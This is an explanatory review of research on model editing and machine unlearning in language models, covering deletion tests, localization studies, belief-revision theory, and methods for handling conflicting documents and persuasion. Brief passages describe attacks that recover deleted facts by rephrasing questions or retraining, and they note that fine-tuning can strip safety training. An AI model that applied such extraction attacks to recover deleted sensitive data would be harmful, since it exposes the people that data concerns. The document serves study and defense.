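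As a remedy, Patil and colleagues tried deleting the answer for five paraphrases of each fact at once. This worked when they tested the model on those five, but failed when the wording differed. More aggressive edits made the deleted answers harder to recover, but also reduced accuracy on similar facts by about 28 points.

An experiment in the appendix suggests that ROME and MEMIT were part of the problem. With constrained fine-tuning, adding paraphrases cut recovery by rephrasing from 29% to 13%. Accuracy on similar facts fell by 27 points with or without the paraphrases, so adding them did no extra harm, but fine-tuning was too destructive to be practical.

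### Bansal's later work on unlearning

Machine unlearning is the broader problem of removing the influence of chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Bansal and Hase co-authored a review of the field, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It calls for defining precisely what a model should forget and testing whether people who try to recover it can do so. *UPCORE* (2025), from Bansal's group, aims to limit the damage unlearning does to a model's other knowledge. It leaves the items that would cause the most damage out of the set to be forgotten.

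*Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (Patil, Sung and colleagues, 2025) extended the deletion tests to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The 500 test questions required outside knowledge, such as the name of a street in a photo. After an edit that made the right answer unlikely, rephrasing the question recovered 39% of the answers, altering the image recovered 32%, and doing both recovered 45.5%. The best defense, which keeps the answer out of the top candidates in the intermediate layers, reduced the success rate of the combined attack to 15.7%. Training on altered questions and images helped this time, reducing that rate to 32.2% with little damage. The edits were a form of fine-tuning, which fits the appendix result from 2023. Patil, Sung and colleagues chose which layer to edit by trial and error, citing the 2023 localization study.

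In medicine, a request to delete data can cover one section of a report, a whole imaging study, a patient or a hospital. Wu, Patil and colleagues (*Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, 2025, published in 2026) built a test with this structure from 512 chest X-ray studies of 64 patients, whom they assigned to eight invented institutions. They trained a medical model on the data and then tried to make it forget a quarter of the institutions. Their method, CHIP, compares the model's internal activity on the records to be deleted with its activity on related records, then removes from selected weights the directions in which the two differ.

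They also retrained a model without the deleted records, which provides the comparison missing from the 2023 study. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and mainly measure the factual accuracy of written answers:

| Model | Records to forget | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| After CHIP | 38.6 | 53.2 |
| Retrained without the records | 19.1 | 97.6 |

CHIP had the largest gap between the two columns of any method tested, but it still destroyed almost half of what the model should have kept. Part of that damage was deliberate, because Wu and colleagues tuned every method until its score on retained records fell to between about 45 and 60. The retrained model correctly answered 68.6% of multiple-choice questions about the deleted records without ever having seen those records, so a correct answer is weak evidence of memory. After CHIP, the model answered 98.2%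 correctly, which is far too high for guessing.

*SAFREE* (2024), another paper Bansal co-wrote, presents a filter that removes unsafe concepts while a model generates images or video, without changing the model's weights. It reduced unsafe outputs by 48% for the image model SDXL and 47% for Stable Diffusion 3. The filter takes little compute and is easy to move from one model to another, but it deletes nothing by the standard of the 2023 study, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

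### Does location matter more for erasing than for overwriting?

Causal Tracing was a poor guide to where to overwrite a fact. Erasing a fact could be different, because the fact must not come back when someone rephrases the question or trains the model further.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that location does matter but that Causal Tracing finds the wrong location. Causal Tracing measures effects on the output, so it tends to pick out the parts of the model that turn a recalled fact into an answer. They instead edited the earlier MLP layers that look up the fact. For facts about athletes, they found these layers by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's internal states, then choosing the layers where their accuracy rose sharply.

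They then fine-tuned only the chosen layers of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. To check whether the old facts were gone, they retrained the models on the correct sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup layers, and as much as 63% after edits at locations chosen by Causal Tracing. Edits to the lookup layers also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

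The multiple-choice advantage also appeared on CounterFact, but the relearning result comes from a single task with only three sports. On the other tasks, the old facts came back either easily or not at all, regardless of which parts Guo and colleagues edited. We also have no independent way to check that the layers they chose are where the model stores the facts.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, got around this by planting the facts themselves. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights:

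1. They trained the model on 90% of the questions, changing any of its weights.
2. They taught it the remaining 10% while changing only a random tenth of the value vectors, the parts of the MLP layers that are thought to hold facts.
3. They made it unlearn those answers, changing either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

Across four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting the planted facts and keeping the rest was about the same in the vectors that learned the facts as in the wrong vectors. If location mattered, unlearning should have worked better in the vectors that learned the facts. With one method on Llama 3.1, for example, the score was 0.619 in the true location and 0.625 in the wrong one. Five runs per condition might be too few to detect a small advantage, but the differences were tiny and went in both directions.

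Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reach a more favorable conclusion about localization. They planted the personal details of invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They split the people into six groups, and training on each group's details could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. The details of three groups were to be forgotten and those of the other three kept.

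They then measured how well each unlearning method targeted the right weights. Their localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted region shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it, so 0.5 means no targeting at all. They compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, a simple gradient method that they allowed to change only the correct weights. For email addresses in the smaller model, the results were:

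| Method | Deleted text still reproduced | Retained text reproduced | Localization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, could not separate the people to be forgotten from the others. OracleGrad was given the location, so its high localization score is expected, but its other results are informative. SimNPO lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues also trained the models further on other people's details and asked about each deleted person 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO protected phone and driver's license numbers equally well.

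This contradicts Lee and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Boglioni and colleagues never ran OracleGrad on an equally large set of wrong weights, so its success could come from the method, its settings, or changing only a limited share of the weights. Lee and colleagues made that comparison and found no benefit from the right location. But they didn't test whether further training would bring the facts back, which is where Guo and colleagues saw the largest difference. Combining the two designs in one experiment could settle whether the right location makes deletion more durable.

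Experimenters can use planted data to test whether a method changes the weights that learned a fact, because they know which weights those are. Such tests can't show that a model trained in the ordinary way keeps each fact in a small set of weights, since ordinary training can change every weight in response to every text. Boglioni and colleagues found that their models could not reliably memorize the details when restricted to 1% or 2% of the weights, and memorized more without the restriction.

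For facts learned in the ordinary way, the best evidence for localization comes from Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They identified vectors in two models' weights that encode particular concepts, and found that existing unlearning methods barely change them. Directly disabling these vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover. The vectors are therefore a good place to intervene, but they may not be the only one.

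Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories very locally. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start, so they would know where to find it later.

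## What would it mean for a model to revise its beliefs rationally?

After an edit changes one answer, even durably, researchers still have to decide what should happen to the others. If a model learns that a politician has moved abroad, some of its answers about that person should change, some should become less certain, and most should stay the same. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers have never defined which answers belong in which group. They trace the difficulty to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades without settling it, and model editing faces the same open problems. Thomas Hofweber is a philosopher at UNC, and the other authors, including Bansal, are computer scientists.

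### Full belief and degrees of belief

AGM theory, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, dates from 1985 and treats belief as all or nothing. An agent holds a set of sentences, sees all their logical consequences and must keep the set consistent. The agent adds any new information that doesn't conflict with its beliefs. When there is a conflict, it should give up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information.

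Suppose someone believes that all of a firm's managers live in Paris and that Ana is one of them, then learns that Ana lives in Lyon. They must give up one of the first two beliefs, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. Philosophers have proposed many rules for choosing but have not agreed on one.

Bayesian theories replace full belief with credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. On learning evidence E, the agent changes its credence in a hypothesis H according to Bayes' theorem:

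P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

The person in the example can now lower both credences by different amounts instead of dropping a belief outright. Hase and colleagues take Bayesian updating as their gold standard because Bayesian agents can systematically outperform others in prediction games such as betting. But the formula needs a starting credence, P(H), which is the source of much of the trouble with editing.

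### Which answers should change?

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems in three groups. Five are about how to define model editing, three are about how to construct tests, and four are about the assumption that models have editable beliefs.

The problem of background beliefs comes from the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple fits the second statement, so seeing one should raise confidence in the first, which seems absurd. The solution is that the size of the increase depends on how many objects the observer thinks are still unseen. If only one is left and every raven so far was black, learning that the last object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions are left, the apple should barely raise confidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the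 same evidence. An edited model's odd answer might likewise follow from its other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked for this.

Other edits fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to the actual one, but it is hard to say whether an American Trudeau is a smaller change than a Canadian Obama. A Bayesian can spread credence over all the options, but a tester still has no obvious number to compare with the model's probability that Obama is American. Many edits that deny a known fact have the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address could be almost anywhere.

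It is also unclear whether a model should accept every edit. Developers want to be able to correct any belief, including central ones, so they should test their methods on drastic changes. But nobody can work out everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. A public chatbot should also resist some of the false claims its users make.

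A typical edit request consists of a prompt ("The Space Needle is in") and an answer ("London"), with no source or context to indicate whether to trust it. Attackers can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training, which developers would like models to resist, so it doesn't work to have models accept changes to their weights and question claims made in conversation.

Even when the right response is clear in principle, it can be hard to label. The 2021 study treated "A viper is venomous" as neutral to whether vipers are vertebrates. The 2024 paper argues instead that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's credence that it is venomous, though even experts may disagree about how much. The earlier standard suited full belief, where only strict entailment matters, but far fewer facts are strictly neutral when beliefs are treated as credences.

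### Agent, simulator or database

Language models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree. On one view, a model infers what kind of author it is simulating and continues the text accordingly. Beliefs would then belong to the simulated authors, and an edit may change what one of them would write without affecting the others. That could explain why edits often fail to carry over to new contexts.

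A model can also be seen as a database, which has no goal of its own to be consistent, so the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions in it. Training on human ratings makes a model more like an agent with a single outlook, because it rewards true and consistent answers, but nobody knows how much. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its accurate imitation of inconsistent text.

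A further difficulty is that a model can express confidence in two ways. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, a model that is 80% confident might give the answer "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%. Or it might give a probability of 100% to the sentence "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". An edit that raises the probability of the title to 95% may not change the stated "80%". Hase and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings moves confidence from the probabilities into the words, but they cannot tell how far without knowing what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 results suggest that the words are a good guide to confidence in the most capable models.

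### A test with known answers

To avoid some of these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting where they could calculate the right response to an edit. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and paired ten relations so that one influences another. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) in a simple formal language. Each fact appeared in ten sentences, at least six of which gave the correct object. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights from scratch on this corpus, and it learned over 90% of the facts.

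A separate Bayesian model supplied the right answers by counting. It starts with one imaginary observation of each option and adds the real ones:

P(option i) = (1 + cᵢ) / Σⱼ (1 + cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the number of sentences that support option i. As an illustration, suppose four sentences place Arthur Green at university A, one at B and none at C. The probabilities are 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. An edit counts as further evidence with a chosen weight. Evidence of weight 1,000 for C raises its probability from 1/8 to 1001/1008, or 99.3%. The reported experiments used the smallest weight that brings the new fact to 95%, which in this example is 132.

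The change then carries over to Green's occupation:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | university) · P(university)

If 70% of A's graduates, 10% of B's and 5% of C's were architects (invented figures), the probability that Green is an architect would fall from 47% to 7% after the smaller update.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with rank-one changes to its MLP layers, a form of fine-tuning very similar to ROME. These are the results for edits that should also have changed the answer about a related fact:

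| Fact tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average error in probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20, 0.04 |
| Related fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34, 0.59 |
| Same relation, different subject | 91% | 90% | 0.21, 0.20 |
| Different relation and subject | 98% | 98% | 0.34, 0.34 |

The fall from 97% to 1% probably means that the model kept its old answer after the correct one had changed, not that the edits damaged the related facts. For instance, after an edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change. It also didn't accept that the sentence stating her new university was "true".

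This standard is open to dispute, however. The Bayesian model predicts people's occupations from where they studied and gives no special weight to sentences that state a particular person's occupation. The transformer had seen ten such sentences for each recorded occupation. Someone who had read ten reports that Coates was a producer would hardly change their mind after learning that she attended a different university. Part of the 1% may therefore reflect a disagreement about what counts as evidence.

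Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models are possible and that they gave theirs the dependencies between relations. They also tested only one editing method on one small model, which never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. A larger model might do better.

### Do norms of rationality apply to language models?

Failing to meet a standard of rationality is a fault only if the standard applies. In *Are language models rational?*, a companion paper by four of the same five authors, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such standards apply to language models. If they do, a model with contradictory beliefs is irrational, as a person would be. If they don't, the model is arational, like a toaster.

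Their answer depends on what makes something a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. Training on text alone gives a model's internal states only the purpose of predicting text, so they would not be beliefs even if they represented the world accurately. Training that rewards truthfulness can make truth their purpose. They can then be beliefs, and the model should be consistent. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and they may be wrong.

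They also propose a way to measure credence. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of every way of agreeing, as(p), and of disagreeing, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. This measures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it would fail for a model that lies.

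The philosopher James Joyce argues that such credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its inaccuracy, the sum of the squared distances from the truth, is 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, reduce these figures to 0.405 and 0.605. The second pair is more accurate either way, so there is no reason to keep the first if the goal is accuracy.

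Hofweber and colleagues argue that Bayesian updating doesn't yet apply to language models because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. Other people make the edits to a model, though the resulting state should still be coherent. This is in some tension with the Wikidata test, since many coherent states differ from the Bayesian answer. By the same argument, a transformer trained only to continue a deliberately noisy corpus probably has no beliefs to revise. The Bayesian answers make more sense as a target for developers than as a rule the model is obliged to follow.

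### Should anyone edit models?

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) reject editing as a way to keep models accurate. They argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, so we should expect them to repeat popular mistakes, such as that Los Angeles is the capital of California. Wikidata alone has over 107 million entries, and facts change faster than anyone could edit them. Choosing which facts to update would introduce bias, and damage to obscure facts would go unnoticed because few tests cover them. Working out all the consequences of a change is computationally intractable in general, even for systems built on explicit logic.

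They would rather keep facts in an external database that the model consults, so that facts can be updated there and users can check the source. They accept editing as a tool for studying how models work.

Hase and colleagues reply that models need to learn new facts over time and that people need control over individual beliefs. They point out that retrieved documents can conflict with what the model has stored, as Pinter and Elhadad concede, and that continual training, another alternative to editing, is much like it. Their reply defends the goal of editing better than it defends the available methods, and the Wikidata results support Pinter and Elhadad's doubts about consequences. But the objection about scale has less force when the edits are few and important. Hase and colleagues have such cases in mind, including removing sensitive information and changing a model's beliefs about which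 goals are worth pursuing.

### Deciding what to trust

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, address the conflict between documents and stored knowledge. Their example is a model whose training data ended when France had hosted the Summer Olympics twice, and which now reads a document from July 2024 giving the number as three. An earlier method, CAD, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

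p(y) ∝ p_with(y) · [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α

CAD fixes α in advance, while AdaCAD, which Bansal co-wrote, recalculates it for each word based on how far the two sets of probabilities diverge, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama 3 8B, CAD raised accuracy from 48% to 78% on questions whose documents contradict stored knowledge, but cut it from 86% to 40% on ordinary trivia. AdaCAD scored 62% on the first set and 83% on the second. Across all models and question sets, it beat CAD by an average of 14.2 points, but ordinary decoding by only 2.4.

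In conversation, the other party may be wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models argue about trivia questions, recorded how the discussions could branch, and trained models to prefer the replies that led to more correct answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Correct when persuasion could help or harm |
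|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 58.0% |
| Resist only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
| Resist and accept | 22.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only to resist persuasion scores best on a misinformation test, but it also rejects most corrections. Training the model both to resist and to accept persuasion also stopped it from backing down when asked "Are you sure?", a question that had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 33 points.

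In a smaller model with the balanced training, the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the rival answer predicted 96% of its decisions to switch or stay. The model chooses the answer it rates as more plausible, so it might reject true but surprising information. AdaCAD has the opposite tendency, because it gives a document more weight the more it conflicts with the model's predictions. Each policy suits a different kind of source, but a standard edit request leaves out what kind of source the information comes from. Stengel-Eskin and his co-authors avoid saying that their models have beliefs, since a model may change its answer without actually accepting the new one.

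In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) study how models express confidence. They trained models on a game in which a simulated listener decides whether to accept an answer, so training depends on both whether the answer is right and whether it convinces the listener. After training, the listener could better tell right answers from wrong ones by how confident they sounded. The models also became much more truthful on a second set of questions and declined to answer more often. Because the method targets the wording of answers, it is unclear whether the models' underlying probabilities are also well calibrated.

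### How far edits spread in newer tests

Later studies of larger models also find edits that succeed without spreading properly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits may succeed through shortcuts that have little to do with meaning. In one example, an edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English but fails when the prompt contains a negation.

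Edits can also change answers they shouldn't, as when an edit about politics alters an answer about music. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict these effects before any edit by comparing the model's internal states for two facts at a single middle layer. The more similar the states, the more an edit to one fact tends to disturb the other. Across five editing methods and three models with up to 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was about 0.70 to 0.92. Baser and colleagues chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of disturbances, which probably makes the correlations higher than for random pairs. Still, the result suggests that some links in the 2021 belief graph seemed random because facts with no connection in meaning may have similar representations inside the model.

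Some recent models make editing easier because they have a separate memory, a table of vectors that the model looks up by short sequences of words. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change only this table. They generate several wordings of each fact and update the entries for all of them together, with smaller changes to entries that many other texts use. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, they compared the method with MoEEdit, which edits the MLP layers of a similar type of model:

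| Method | Edited prompts | New wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

The edits also held up as more followed. After 5,000, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks.

On questions that combine several facts, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best competing method when the model reasoned step by step, but no better than plain fine-tuning when it answered at once. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the intermediate steps triggers the updated entries. The model thus infers the consequences of new facts mainly when it spells out its reasoning. These tests cover only consequences that follow with certainty, unlike the probable ones in the Wikidata test.
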